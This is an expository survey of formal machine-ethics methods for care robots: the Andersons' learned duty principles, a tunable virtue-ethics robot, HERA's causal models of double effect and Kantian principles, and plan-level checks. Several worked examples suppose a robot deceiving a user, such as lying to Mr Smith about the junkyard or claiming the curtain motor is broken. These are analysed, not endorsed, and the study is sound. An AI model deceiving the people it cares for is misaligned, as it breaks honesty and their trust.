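Each action gets one whole number per duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, give plausible numbers for one of the Andersons' cases, in which a robot must decide whether to notify the overseer after a patient is reminded to take a medicine and declines it. The medicine would make him slightly more comfortable, and missing it will do him no harm.

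| | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Advantage of not notifying | 0 | −2 | +4 |

The Andersons take the answer to be "don't notify", relying on work in biomedical ethics. They reach it by having a program learn a principle from cases on which ethicists agree, rather than by adding up the rows.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) explain the method in *GenEth*. The program compares two actions by subtracting one action's row from the other's, as in the last line of the table. A principle is a list of minimum differences, such as "at least −3 on autonomy". If the first action meets all the minimums, the principle ranks it above the second. The program starts with minimums so low that every action passes, then raises them until the principle no longer gives any answer that the ethicists rejected. If this excludes an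 answer they accepted, the program adds an alternative list of minimums, joined by "or".

In the comfort case, the rejected answer is to notify. It is 4 points worse on autonomy, so a minimum of −3 is enough to exclude it.

Now add an invented second case in which missing the medicine will hurt the patient and the ethicists agree that the robot should notify. Notifying scores (1, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (−1, −1, 2), with the duties in the same order as before. The old principle gives the wrong answer here, because it looks only at autonomy. Write Δ*h* for the first action's advantage in preventing harm and Δ*a* for its advantage in autonomy. Following the Andersons' procedure by hand gives a new principle, under which the first action is preferable if

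Δ*h* ≥ 1, or (Δ*h* ≥ −1 and Δ*a* ≥ −3).

In these two cases, the robot therefore prevents harm if there is harm to prevent, and otherwise respects the patient's decision. The Andersons' own principle is similar. The robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote his welfare.

A principle learned from two cases leaves gaps. If the actions differ by exactly 1 on harm, the formula above ranks each of them over the other, and the ethicists would have to supply a third case. The program also detects contradictions, in which two cases have identical numbers but opposite answers. The ethicists must then either name a feature they had left out or widen the scale. So a score of +2 for autonomy only serves to distinguish the cases the ethicists have agreed on, and doesn't measure anything.

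The robot uses the principle to rank its possible actions and takes the highest-ranked one, as Anderson, Anderson and Berenz describe in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*. The actions' scores change over time. Suppose the doctor has entered that missing the dose will cause harm after six hours. When the patient first refuses the dose, no harm is imminent, the scores are those in the table, and the robot leaves him alone. Six hours later, the scores match those of the second case, and the robot emails the doctor. The robot estimates the patient's condition from the time elapsed and the doctor's forecast, without ever checking how he is.

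Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, tested their principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers (88 per cent). One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the ethicists agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85 per cent). About 60 per cent of the questions came from the cases used in training. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the system, which is encouraging, though they were judging written descriptions and not a robot's reading of a patient. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment.

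Hooker and Kim object to the reliance on ethicists' intuitions because they think irrelevant details can sway ethicists as easily as anyone else. The Andersons reply that most ethicists would agree about the narrow situations such robots will face, and that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree. But Hooker and Kim point out that declining to choose is also a choice. For example, a reminder robot that does nothing because ethicists disagree lets the patient miss his dose.

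Hooker and Kim also object to the autonomy scores. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand shareholders by having an innocent manager sent to prison. They argue that the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, although −2 was enough when only one person stood to gain. This is slightly unfair, since the learned principle compares each duty with its own minimum and never adds the duties up. But a similar problem remains, because the reminder principle lets a severe loss of welfare override autonomy and doesn't rule out counting ten thousand small losses as one severe loss. The ethicists would have to add such a case, and probably another duty.

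### The ethically tunable robot

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, start from the same problem but let each care home adjust the "character" of their robot, which exists only in simulation. They take the idea from virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses.

A resident postpones a reminder, then acknowledges it but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker, record the missed dose in a log that the worker reads several times a week, or remind the resident again. Its two fixed rules are that it must not disobey the resident and that it must report anyone who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. In the scoring, reporting is equivalent to disobeying the resident, so the two rules conflict.

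The robot gives each action an autonomy score and a wellbeing score. For autonomy, obeying an instruction scores 1, recording the missed dose 0.5, and reporting it −0.7. A follow-up reminder scores −0.1 times the number of follow-ups. The wellbeing score is the most likely value of a probability distribution that gets worse with the importance of the medicine and the number of missed doses. Under the published formulas, recording one missed painkiller has a wellbeing score of about −0.5, and recording the third in a row about −0.8. Reporting has wellbeing scores of the same size, but positive.

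The robot also searches a database of past cases for the three most similar ones, and uses them to infer whether an expert would accept the action and for the sake of which value. A single practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care supplied all the expert opinions.

The evaluator algorithm then combines the rules, the expert opinion and the character for each action:

1. If the expert opinion favours the action and it breaks no rule, the action is acceptable.
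2. If the expert opinion is against the action and it breaks a rule, it is unacceptable.
3. If the expert opinion favours an action that breaks a rule, the action must fit the robot's character. The value behind the opinion must reach a positive threshold, which falls as the character's weight for that value rises. The other value must not fall below (*C* − 10)/10, where *C* is its weight. The action must also pass a risk test.
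4. If the expert opinion is against an action that breaks no rule, the robot tests the value behind the opinion against (*C* − 10)/10 and then applies the risk test. An action that passes both remains acceptable despite the expert.

To test risk, the algorithm multiplies each possible wellbeing value by its probability density and takes the largest product, presumably ignoring the minus sign on bad outcomes. That product must not exceed (e^(*R*/4.17) − 1)/10, where *R* is the character's willingness to take risks. The limit is about 0.06 when *R* is 2, 0.23 when it is 5, and 1 when it is 10.

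In an invented example, a character has a weight of 7 for autonomy and 4 for wellbeing, and the expert would only record one missed painkiller, out of respect for the resident's choice. Not reporting it breaks the reporting rule, so step 3 applies. If the positive threshold mirrors the negative one, autonomy must score at least (10 − 7)/10 = 0.3, and recording scores 0.5. Wellbeing must not fall below (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6, and it scores about −0.5. The robot may therefore break the rule if the risk is low enough. By the third missed dose, it can no longer do so, because wellbeing has dropped to about −0.8.

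Ramanayake and Nallur simulated four characters in six situations. Three of the situations show the range:

| Character | Painkiller, none missed before | Painkiller, two missed before | Insulin, none missed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy first, very cautious | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding | Alerts at once |
| Autonomy first, takes risks | Records after two follow-ups | Records after one follow-up | Alerts at once |
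| Moderate | Records after two follow-ups | Keeps reminding | Alerts at once |
| Wellbeing first, takes risks | Follows up, then alerts | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |

The moderate robot fails here by nagging. After the resident has missed two painkillers, the robot won't just record the third missed dose because that would harm wellbeing too much, and it won't alert the care worker because that would reduce autonomy too much. So it keeps reminding the resident. The algorithm tests each action separately and never compares the remaining action with those it has rejected. By the robot's own scores, the seventh follow-up is as bad for autonomy as calling the care worker.

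Two ethicists rated the robots from 1 to 5, and this behaviour received a 2, the only one of 48 ratings below 3. The high ratings are less impressive than they look, because the ethicists had to take each robot's character, rules and expert advice into account. A good rating therefore meant partly that the robot had acted in character. One ethicist, for example, marked down the autonomy-first robots for following the expert's advice too readily in one situation.

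Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that one set of weights cannot produce every combination a care home might want, such as a robot that is lenient about blood-pressure tablets and strict about painkillers. They say that a different model of character could solve this, and that staff can also edit individual cases in the database. They describe the system as a deliberately simplified illustration that is not for real-world use.

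### Whose scores, and which facts

When a robot ranks outcomes, moral disagreements become disagreements about how much weight to give each value. Ramanayake and Nallur see adjustable weights as an advantage, since expectations of a care robot differ from place to place and each home can choose its own settings. But when a home lowers the weight for autonomy, it makes its residents' refusals count for less, and the residents may have had no say. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues respond to the lack of an agreed moral theory by drawing their robot's cases from several theories, but somebody still has to choose the theories and the cases.

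The scores also depend on facts about the person that none of these robots finds out. Ramanayake and Nallur give silent recording a positive autonomy score on the assumption that the resident means to miss the dose. If he has forgotten, there is no decision to respect, and another reminder would help him do what he wants. The robot cannot tell whether he forgot or chose to miss the dose, and it gives silent recording the same score in either case.

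The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult. Hooker and Kim quote a version of the learned principle under which a health worker should challenge a patient's decision only if it "isn't fully autonomous". The reminder robot's principle lacks this condition, although the most important thing to know before overriding a patient may be whether he understands what he is refusing.

The same gap affects the robot at the hole. On Hooker and Kim's account, an action violates someone's autonomy if it interferes with what she has decided to do. Stopping someone who hasn't seen the hole doesn't violate her autonomy, because she never decided to walk into it, but stopping someone who means to jump across does. The consequence engine has only a person's speed and direction to work with, and these may be the same in both cases.

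In the curtain example, a consequence engine of this kind would have to start its simulation with the user either dressed or undressed. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to her being undressed. If it simulates only the likelier situation, opening the curtains scores +2 and refusing scores −2, so it opens them. If it weighs both situations by their probabilities, the expected value of opening is −4.6 and that of refusing is −1.4, so it refuses. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot uses probabilities only for how a missed dose will affect the resident, so it too would need someone to tell it whether the user was dressed.

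## Judging an action by its effects, means and intentions

A robot that only ranks outcomes ignores how it brings them about. If a lie gets someone to exercise and does little other damage, it scores well. Many people would object that it matters whether a harm is a side effect of doing good or the means of doing it. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library that can represent this difference. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", takes one description of a situation and checks each available action against several ethical principles.

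In one of their examples, a care robot has to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. He is very unmotivated, so the robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. He believes it, does his daily exercises and is healthy as a result.

### Causal agency models

HERA describes a situation with a causal agency model, *M* = (*A*, *C*, *F*, *I*, *u*, *W*). For Mr Smith, the six parts are:

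- *A*, the actions: *a*₁ (the robot lies) and *a*₂ (it refrains from lying).
- *C*, the consequences: *c*₁ (Mr Smith has a false belief), *c*₂ (he is motivated), *c*₃ (he exercises) and *c*₄ (he is healthy). Each is either true or false.
- *F*, the structural equations, which specify what makes each consequence true: *c*₁ := *a*₁, *c*₂ := *c*₁, *c*₃ := *c*₂ and *c*₄ := *c*₃. The sign := means that the left side takes its truth value from the right side.
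- *I*, the intentions, a set for each action. For the lie, *I*(*a*₁) = {*a*₁, *c*₄}, so the robot intends to lie and intends Mr Smith to be healthy. A set may include only consequences that the action influences.
- *u*, the utilities, whole numbers for how good or bad things are: −1 for the false belief, +5 for health and −5 for ill health. Everything else here counts as 0.
- *W*, the options. Each option makes exactly one action true.

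The equations must not be circular, so once the robot picks an option, it can work out every consequence in turn. If it lies, all four consequences are true, and if it refrains, all four are false.

The model also defines causation. One thing is a *but-for cause* of another if both are true and the second would have been false had the first been false. In symbols, *y* ⇝ *φ* holds in option *w* when

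*M*, *w* ⊨ *y* ∧ *φ* and *M*₍¬*y*₎, *w* ⊨ ¬*φ*.

The sign ⊨ means "makes true", and *M*₍¬*y*₎ is the same model with *y* forced to be false, regardless of its equation. Suppose the robot lies but we force *c*₁ to be false, so that Mr Smith doesn't believe the lie. Then he isn't motivated, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy. His false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his health.

### Three verdicts on one lie

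The *utilitarian principle* permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. Lying gives −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining gives −5, so the principle permits only the lie.

The *Pareto principle* permits an option unless another option dominates it. Write Good(*x*) and Bad(*x*) for the sets of good and bad consequences of option *x*. Then *x* dominates *y* if

Good(*y*) ⊆ Good(*x*) and Bad(*x*) ⊆ Bad(*y*),

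and the two options differ in at least one of these sets. In words, *x* keeps everything good about *y*, adds nothing bad, and improves on *y* somewhere. Lying adds a false belief that refraining would avoid, and refraining loses the health that lying would bring. Neither dominates the other, so the principle permits both. It would do so even if the lie saved Mr Smith's life, because it ignores the size of the numbers.

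The *principle of double effect* comes from Catholic theology. It allows some harms as side effects that it would forbid as means. HERA turns it into five conditions, all of which an action must meet:

| Condition | In symbols | The lie |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself is good or neutral | *u*(*a*) ≥ 0 | Met: lying as such has utility 0 |
| The robot intends nothing bad | *u*(*c*) ≥ 0 for every intended *c* | Met: it intends health |
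| The robot intends something good | *u*(*c*) > 0 for some intended *c* | Met: health is worth +5 |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | No *c* ⇝ *c*′ with *u*(*c*) < 0 and *u*(*c*′) > 0 | Not met: the false belief brings about the health |
| The good that the action causes outweighs the bad | The utilities of everything the action causes add up to more than 0 | Met: −1 + 5 = 4 |

Double effect therefore forbids the lie. Raising the value of health to 5,000 would not change this, because the ban on bad means applies however large the benefit. An engineer who thinks lying is wrong in itself could instead assign the −1 to *a*₁, and the lie would then fail the condition on the action itself.

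A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The one death does not save the five, who would be just as safe if the side track were empty. HERA therefore treats the death as a side effect, and double effect permits the diversion.

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) require an action's net utility to exceed a positive number γ, which someone has to choose. With a threshold of zero, a tiny net benefit could justify a serious side effect.

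HERA is less clear about refraining. Lindner and colleagues mark it "not applicable" under double effect in their table of results, but call it permissible in the text. Taken literally, the conditions would forbid refraining, because a robot that refrains causes nothing good and presumably intends nothing good. Mr Smith's robot would then have no permitted action.

The problem is how they model inaction. None of the equations contains *a*₂, so refraining can let harm happen but never causes it. Philosophers disagree about that distinction. It fits care robots poorly, because a reminder robot that stays silent while a patient forgets his insulin would not count as causing any harm that follows.

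Lindner and colleagues don't single out one principle as the best. They argue that an action is more likely to be widely acceptable if several principles permit it, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a human when its principles conflict. Their prototype robot, IMMANUEL, can also report which condition an action violates, for instance that lying to Mr Smith would use a bad means. Such a report is more informative than a low score, but it doesn't help a robot that has to act when nobody is there to ask.

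### Rescuing one of two people

HERA grew out of earlier work on the robot that had to save two "humans" from a hole and sometimes wavered so long that it saved neither. *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (Bentzen, 2016) proposed a formal semantics with actions, causes, intentions and utilities, and applied double effect to that dilemma. In this semantics, whether the principle permits an action depends on whether a particular formula is true.

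This reconstruction of the case uses HERA's later definitions, and its equations and numbers are not Bentzen's. The robot can rescue the first person (*r*₁), rescue the second (*r*₂) or do nothing. Each person falls unless the robot rescues them, so *f*₁ := ¬*r*₁ and *f*₂ := ¬*r*₂. Each fall is worth −1 and each avoided fall is worth +1.

Suppose the robot rescues the first person, intending only to prevent that fall. The second person's fall is not a means to this, because the first person would be just as safe if the second had stopped in time. The rescue does not cause the second fall either, because the second person still falls when the but-for test makes *r*₁ false without making *r*₂ true. The only valued consequence the rescue causes is one avoided fall, worth +1. Double effect therefore permits the rescue, and by symmetry it permits rescuing the second person instead.

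This gives the robot a justification for leaving one person in danger, but it does not break the tie between the two rescues. The other two principles also permit both rescues, and they forbid doing nothing, because each rescue totals 0 while doing nothing totals −2, and each rescue Pareto-dominates doing nothing. Double effect is mainly a test for actions that do harm and is less useful for deciding when a robot must help.

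The principle has a stranger result when a rescue involves a collision. In the scoring example from the last section, the robot bumps into a person to stop her from reaching the hole. Suppose the bump is worth −4 and avoiding the fall +10. Double effect still forbids the robot to save her this way, because the bump is bad and is the means of preventing the fall.

Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, argues that a Pareto principle suits most civilian robots, including many rescue robots, and that double effect should be reserved for disasters and military settings, where many lives may be at stake. Under his Pareto principle, a robot should improve matters for most of the people involved without making anyone worse off, whereas HERA's version compares lists of consequences. Bentzen also discusses how hard it is to find precise criteria for telling these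 contexts apart.

### The man in the boat

Lindner and colleagues include a case that is harder to reconcile with their definition of causation. An overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he will die and the other three passengers will live. Otherwise all four will drown.

Let *a* be throwing him overboard. The equations are:

- *s* := ¬*a* (the boat sinks if nobody throws him out)
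- *d* := *a* ∨ *s* (he dies if they throw him out or the boat sinks)
- *t* := *s* (the other three die if the boat sinks)

His death is worth −1 and his survival +1. The deaths of the other three are worth −3 and their survival +3. The crew intend to save the three.

Across the three dilemmas, HERA gives these verdicts, where "required" means that the principle forbids the alternative:

| Principle | Lie to Mr Smith | Divert the trolley | Throw the man overboard |
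|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Required | Required | Required |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Required |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

The Pareto principle requires the crew to throw him overboard because he dies either way, so the throw makes nothing on the list worse. Double effect permits the throw for a related reason. If the crew had not thrown him overboard (*a* false), the boat would have sunk and he would have died anyway. The throw is therefore not a but-for cause of his death, and his death is not counted when weighing the good effects against the bad.

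Most people would say that someone who throws a man into the sea, where he drowns, has killed him. Theorists of causation know that the but-for test can miss an obvious cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

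Halpern's solution is to allow some of the other facts to stay as they actually were while the supposed cause changes. On his modified definition, *X* = *x* is a cause of *φ* if both occurred and there are other variables *W*, with actual values *w*, such that

[*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*.

That is, *φ* would not have happened if *X* had been different and *W* had kept its actual values. (A further clause removes irrelevant extras from the cause.) Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and with that fact held fixed, the bottle would have stayed whole if Suzy hadn't thrown.

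The boat never sank. If we hold that fact fixed, the man would have lived if nobody had thrown him overboard, so on Halpern's definition the throw caused his death. *Actual causality* is still being studied, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses this modified definition and lists several later refinements. In some of these, a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is enough to produce the outcome. The throw seems to meet that definition too, since it is enough by itself to kill him.

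The richer definition changes the description of what the crew did but not the verdict. His death now counts in the balance, which is still positive at −1 + 3 = 2. The death is still not a means, because the other three would be just as safe if he survived in the water.

In other cases the definition of causation does change the verdict. Suppose a user is undressed and asks the care robot to open the curtains, and a timer will open them a moment later if the robot does not. Carrying out her request is worth +2 and exposing her is worth −22, which add up to the −20 used earlier for opening the curtains on an undressed user. Under the but-for test, the robot does not cause the exposure, because the timer would have exposed her anyway, so the balance is +2 and double effect permits opening the curtains. Under Halpern's definition, the robot does cause the exposure, because the timer did not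 in fact open the curtains, so the balance is −20 and double effect forbids opening them. The but-for test would therefore permit a robot to do almost any harm that something else was about to do.

Definitions of harm divide in a similar way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal from counterfactual accounts. Under a causal account, a decision harms someone if it causes harm. Under a counterfactual account, it harms her only if she would otherwise have been better off. The crew harm the man on the causal account but not on the counterfactual one. Engineers who choose a causal test for a robot therefore take a side in this dispute.

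The boat case raises another problem that better causal tests don't solve. The crew can claim that they only needed to get the man's weight off the boat and didn't need him to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists this "problem of closeness" among the criticisms of the principle. A harm can be so close to the means that separating the two looks like an excuse. In HERA, whether they are separate depends on which variables the model includes. If it had a variable for "the man is in the sea", worth −1, that bad state would be the means of keeping the boat afloat, and double effect would forbid throwing him overboard.

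### Plans with several steps

A care robot's task usually takes several actions, such as switching on a light, fetching clothes, helping the user dress and then opening the curtains. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extend the principles to whole sequences of actions, in which later events can also happen on their own at fixed times. They argue that judging each step separately can go wrong, because a step that makes things temporarily worse may be necessary for a much better result.

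In this version, the robot's goal replaces the list of intentions. Double effect permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has positive total utility.

To test whether a harm is a means, a program removes the harmful effect from some of the steps, leaves everything else in place, and checks whether the robot still reaches its goal. It has to try different combinations of steps. If a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, removing the light from only one leaves the room lit, so the program must remove both. But if a plan presses a switch twice, removing both presses doesn't change whether the lamp ends up on or off, so the program must remove only one to see a difference.

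The number of combinations can double with each added step that has the effect. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking whether a plan satisfies double effect is coNP-complete, the same worst-case difficulty as deriving duties from SLEEC rules. Checking the utilitarian principle requires a comparison with every state the robot could have reached, which makes it PSPACE-complete, a class thought to be harder. The plans for dressing someone are probably short enough for either check.

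Their model of the footbridge case shows the problem of closeness again. Someone can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a big man off a bridge onto the track, which kills him and saves five people. The model uses a single fact, "dead on the track", so removing the death also removes the obstacle, and double effect treats the death as a means. Double effect also forbids the push because the model gives pushing itself a negative value. If the model had separate facts for the man's body being on the track and his death, the death would no longer be a means.

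Judging a plan by its final state has some odd results. In the two-person rescue, a plan that saves one person ends with one safe (+1) and one fallen (−1). The total is 0, which is not positive, so the plan version of double effect forbids the rescue, although the single-action version permits it. This is because the plan version counts everything true at the end, including a fall the robot could not prevent, while the single-action version counts only what the robot causes.

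A harm that is over by the end of the plan is also left out of the total. If the robot opens the curtains on an undressed user and then closes them, she is no longer exposed in the final state. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when a harm occurs and stays true afterwards, but the engineer has to remember to add it. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) needs no such fact because it writes values in temporal logic, which can express "the user is never exposed". It ranks the values by priority and compares plans on lower-priority values only when they tie on the higher ones. But this ranking does not test whether a harm was a means to the robot's goal.

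Checking whether a finished plan is acceptable is also easier than finding an acceptable one. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, worked on generating plans that follow a do-no-harm principle. This principle forbids a plan if it ends in a harm that skipping some of its steps would have avoided.

### Who writes the model, and who is in it

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that people have to build causal agency models by hand. A probabilistic version of HERA can learn from people's praise and criticism what they value, but someone still has to supply the equations and intentions.

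Even experts can get a small model wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home modelled in Juno, a new implementation of HERA. A fire breaks out at night, and people can leave only if they can see, so the house should switch on the lights and evacuate everyone. The researchers gave "lights on" a value of −1 because using electricity consumes resources, and "people are safe" a value of +10. The lights were therefore a bad means to a good end, and the principle of double effect forbade the evacuation.

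The model looked straightforward, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it without noticing the problem. The researchers who built Juno could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. Electricity use doesn't help anyone see, so it becomes a side effect.

The same repair would make the lie to Mr Smith permissible. An engineer could give the false belief a value of 0 and add a consequence, "Mr Smith has been wronged", worth −1. That wrong doesn't cause his health, so it is a side effect, and the lie passes all five conditions. HERA does not determine which model is correct. The repair seems reasonable for the lights and like cheating for the lie, but that judgement comes from the reader's moral views.

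Intentions are just as easy to rewrite. The engineer lists what the robot intends, so the robot meets the condition of intending nothing bad whenever the engineer leaves the harm off the list. An alternative is to infer the robot's intentions from its reasons for choosing an action. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a definition by Ward and colleagues, on which an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. On this definition, the robot intends Mr Smith's false belief, because if he were going to hold that belief anyway, the robot could get him to exercise without lying. HERA's list includes only the lie and his health.

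The other limitation Lindner and colleagues name is that the models do not represent people as separate agents. The utilities show that good and bad things happen, but not whether they happen to the same person. Double effect therefore treats bumping a woman to save her from a hole like harming one person to benefit another.

Later models, which Bentzen and Lindner based on Kant's ethics, do list the people involved, and they record which actions and consequences affect each person and whether the effect is good or bad. *Formal Ethics for Social Robots* (Bentzen, 2017) gives the definitions, and *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes their implementation in HERA. On one reading, an action treats someone as a means if it affects them in a way that helps bring about the action's goal. It treats them as an end if some part of the goal is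 good for them and no part is bad for them. The principle forbids treating anyone as a means without also treating them as an end.

The principle can forbid an action that harms nobody. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Alice's happiness is a means to his goal but not part of it, so the principle forbids the gift.

The principle also permits the rescue by collision. The bump affects the woman and helps achieve the goal, but that goal is her own safety, so the robot treats her as an end too. The principle likewise permits the lie to Mr Smith, because the goal is his own health. This is surprising for a principle taken from Kant, who condemned lying even for good ends. In both cases the robot harms someone for that person's own good, but most people would probably see a difference, because the woman would want the robot to stop her, while Mr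 Smith might well resent the lie. The model does not represent what either of them would want.

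## What the robot must know about a person

Each ethical decision rule depends on only some facts about a person. A robot may be able to apply a rule about exposure, which depends on what the person is wearing, but not a rule about refusals, because it doesn't know what she has decided.

To apply a rule, a robot needs any fact about a person that can change the rule's verdict when everything else stays the same. For example, if situations *s* and *s*′ differ only in whether she is in pain, and V(*a*, *s*) ≠ V(*a*, *s*′) for some action *a*, the robot needs to know whether she is in pain. If the verdicts match for every action in every such pair of situations, the robot can apply the rule without knowing, however much the pain matters to her.

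The table applies this test to the rules described so far and to two versions of the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you".

| Rule | Physical condition | Feelings | Wishes | Beliefs | Consent | Capacity to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with exceptions (curtain rule) | Whether she is dressed | Whether she is highly distressed | Only whether she asked | No | No | No |
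| Outcome ranking | How each action would leave her | If the scores count them | To predict what she will do | To predict what she will do | If the scores count it | If the scores count it |
| Balanced duties (reminder robot) | Harm and benefit at stake | No | Whether she refuses | No | Only as a refusal | No: the designers assume it |
| Pareto | Whether each effect is good or bad | If listed as good or bad | If listed as good or bad | If a false belief counts as bad | If acting without it counts as bad | No |
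| Double effect | Each effect's size and cause | If listed, with size and cause | If listed, with size and cause | Whether a false belief is a means | If acting without it counts as bad | No |
| Golden Rule, own preferences | The condition to imagine oneself in | The agent uses its own | The agent uses its own | No | No | No |
| Golden Rule, others' preferences | How it affects what she wants | As far as she cares about them | All that the action affects | Whether her wishes rest on a mistake | Whether she would accept the action | Whether her stated wishes are a reliable guide |

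A "no" means only that the verdict does not depend on the fact. For example, the curtain rule gives the same verdict whether or not the user remembers that she is undressed. An engineer could add a clause about this, and the robot would then have to find out what she remembers.

A robot needs less detail to apply the Pareto principle than to apply double effect, which also depends on the size of each harm and how it comes about. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), argue that a morally competent robot must represent the means, ends and side effects of actions. When the means is a change in someone's beliefs, as with the lie to Mr Smith, the robot needs a model of how those beliefs affect what he does.

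### Exposure and deception

Suppose an undressed user asks a robot to open the curtains. To refuse without embarrassing her, the robot could claim that the curtain motor is broken.

A rule against exposing her does not forbid this, because the curtains stay closed. To apply the rule, the robot needs to know whether she is undressed and whether anyone can see in, but not what she believes about the motor.

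A ban on deception requires the robot to know more about her. On a simple definition, the robot deceives her if its action leads her to believe something false that she would not otherwise have believed. The robot therefore has to estimate what she will believe if it makes the claim and if it doesn't. If she watched the motor work a minute ago, she may not believe the excuse, in which case the attempt to deceive her fails. The robot can also deceive her with a true statement, such as "the motor is due for a service", if she concludes from it that the curtains won't open.

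A robot needs less information to follow a ban on lying than a ban on deception, because it only has to compare what it is about to say with what its own evidence supports. This makes a ban on lying easier to program, but the robot could still mislead people with carefully chosen true statements.

The wording of a ban can also change what the robot must know. Scheutz and Malle describe two additions to their robot software. One checks each planned action against a list of forbidden actions, and the other checks whether a planned state would imply a forbidden state. The first can handle "Do not give medicine without permission", because the robot only has to check its messages. The second is needed for "Do not let the patient become dehydrated", and the robot has to know how much the patient has drunk and perhaps how hot the room is. Scheutz and Malle point out that people often find it easier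 to name a bad state than to list every action that could lead to it, but they acknowledge that the robot's reasoning about what leads there might never finish unless someone limits it.

### Two versions of the Golden Rule

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, distinguishes two versions of the Golden Rule. One needs hardly any information about other people, since everyone knows how they would like others to treat them, but the other needs more.

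In the first version, the agent checks whether it would accept having the action done to it. With *n* possible actions and *p* preferences, it makes at most *n* × *p* checks, so the time needed grows at most in proportion to *np*, written O(*np*). This version is fast, but it ignores the differences between people. Kant's counter-example is a judge whom the rule would forbid to send a criminal to prison, because the judge would not like to go to prison himself.

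In the second version, the agent uses the preferences of the people its action affects. If there are *n* possible actions and *o* other people, each with *p* preferences, the number of checks rises to *n* × *p* × *o*, or O(*npo*). Stenseke calculates that checking two actions against five preferences for each of 8 billion people would take 80 billion computations, which an ordinary computer can manage. With the same number of actions and preferences, a care robot that considers only the user, her daughter and a neighbour needs 30 computations.

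The main difficulty is knowing how each action affects everyone's preferences. The figure O(*npo*) assumes that the agent already has perfect knowledge of this and leaves out the work of acquiring it. Stenseke notes that this knowledge may be hard to get even in a small group. A robot could finish the 30 checks almost instantly and still get the wrong answer because it has the daughter's preferences wrong.

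The two versions give opposite verdicts in a variant of the curtain example. The robot knows that the user is undressed and that a neighbour can see in. A robot has no modesty of its own, so in practice "its" preferences are those an engineer gave it. Suppose the engineer is a private person and the user is a retired life model who doesn't mind who sees her. The numbers are invented, and refusing scores 0.

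| | Engineer's preferences | User's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Having the request granted | +2 | +5 |
| Being seen undressed | −22 | −1 |
| Total for opening the curtains | −20 | +4 |

Under the first version the robot refuses to open the curtains, and under the second it opens them. If the engineer were relaxed about privacy and the user were not, the verdicts would swap, and a robot following the first version would expose the user even though she minded very much. The engineer's preferences are settled before the robot leaves the factory, but the robot has to learn the user's preferences in her home, and a mistake about the −1 could be serious.

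The second version also leaves open how to combine the preferences of several people. Suppose the neighbour would rather not see her, and this counts as −3. Adding the scores gives +1, so the robot opens the curtains. But if everyone affected has to find the action acceptable, the neighbour can veto it. The judge has the same difficulty. The criminal doesn't want to go to prison, but victims and the public may want him there, and someone has to decide how much their preferences count against his.

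Stenseke adds a third version: apply the Golden Rule as you would want others to apply it. This lets an agent consider how people want their preferences to be taken into account. One user may want a robot to take her at her word, while another may want it to protect her from requests she will regret. Stenseke argues that analysing how much computation this version needs would require "a computational specification of an adult human being". Even that might not be enough for a care robot, because the adults Stenseke has in mind can act intentionally, with understanding and free from the control of others, and some people in care have partly lost those abilities.

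### A patient in pain and an unreachable supervisor

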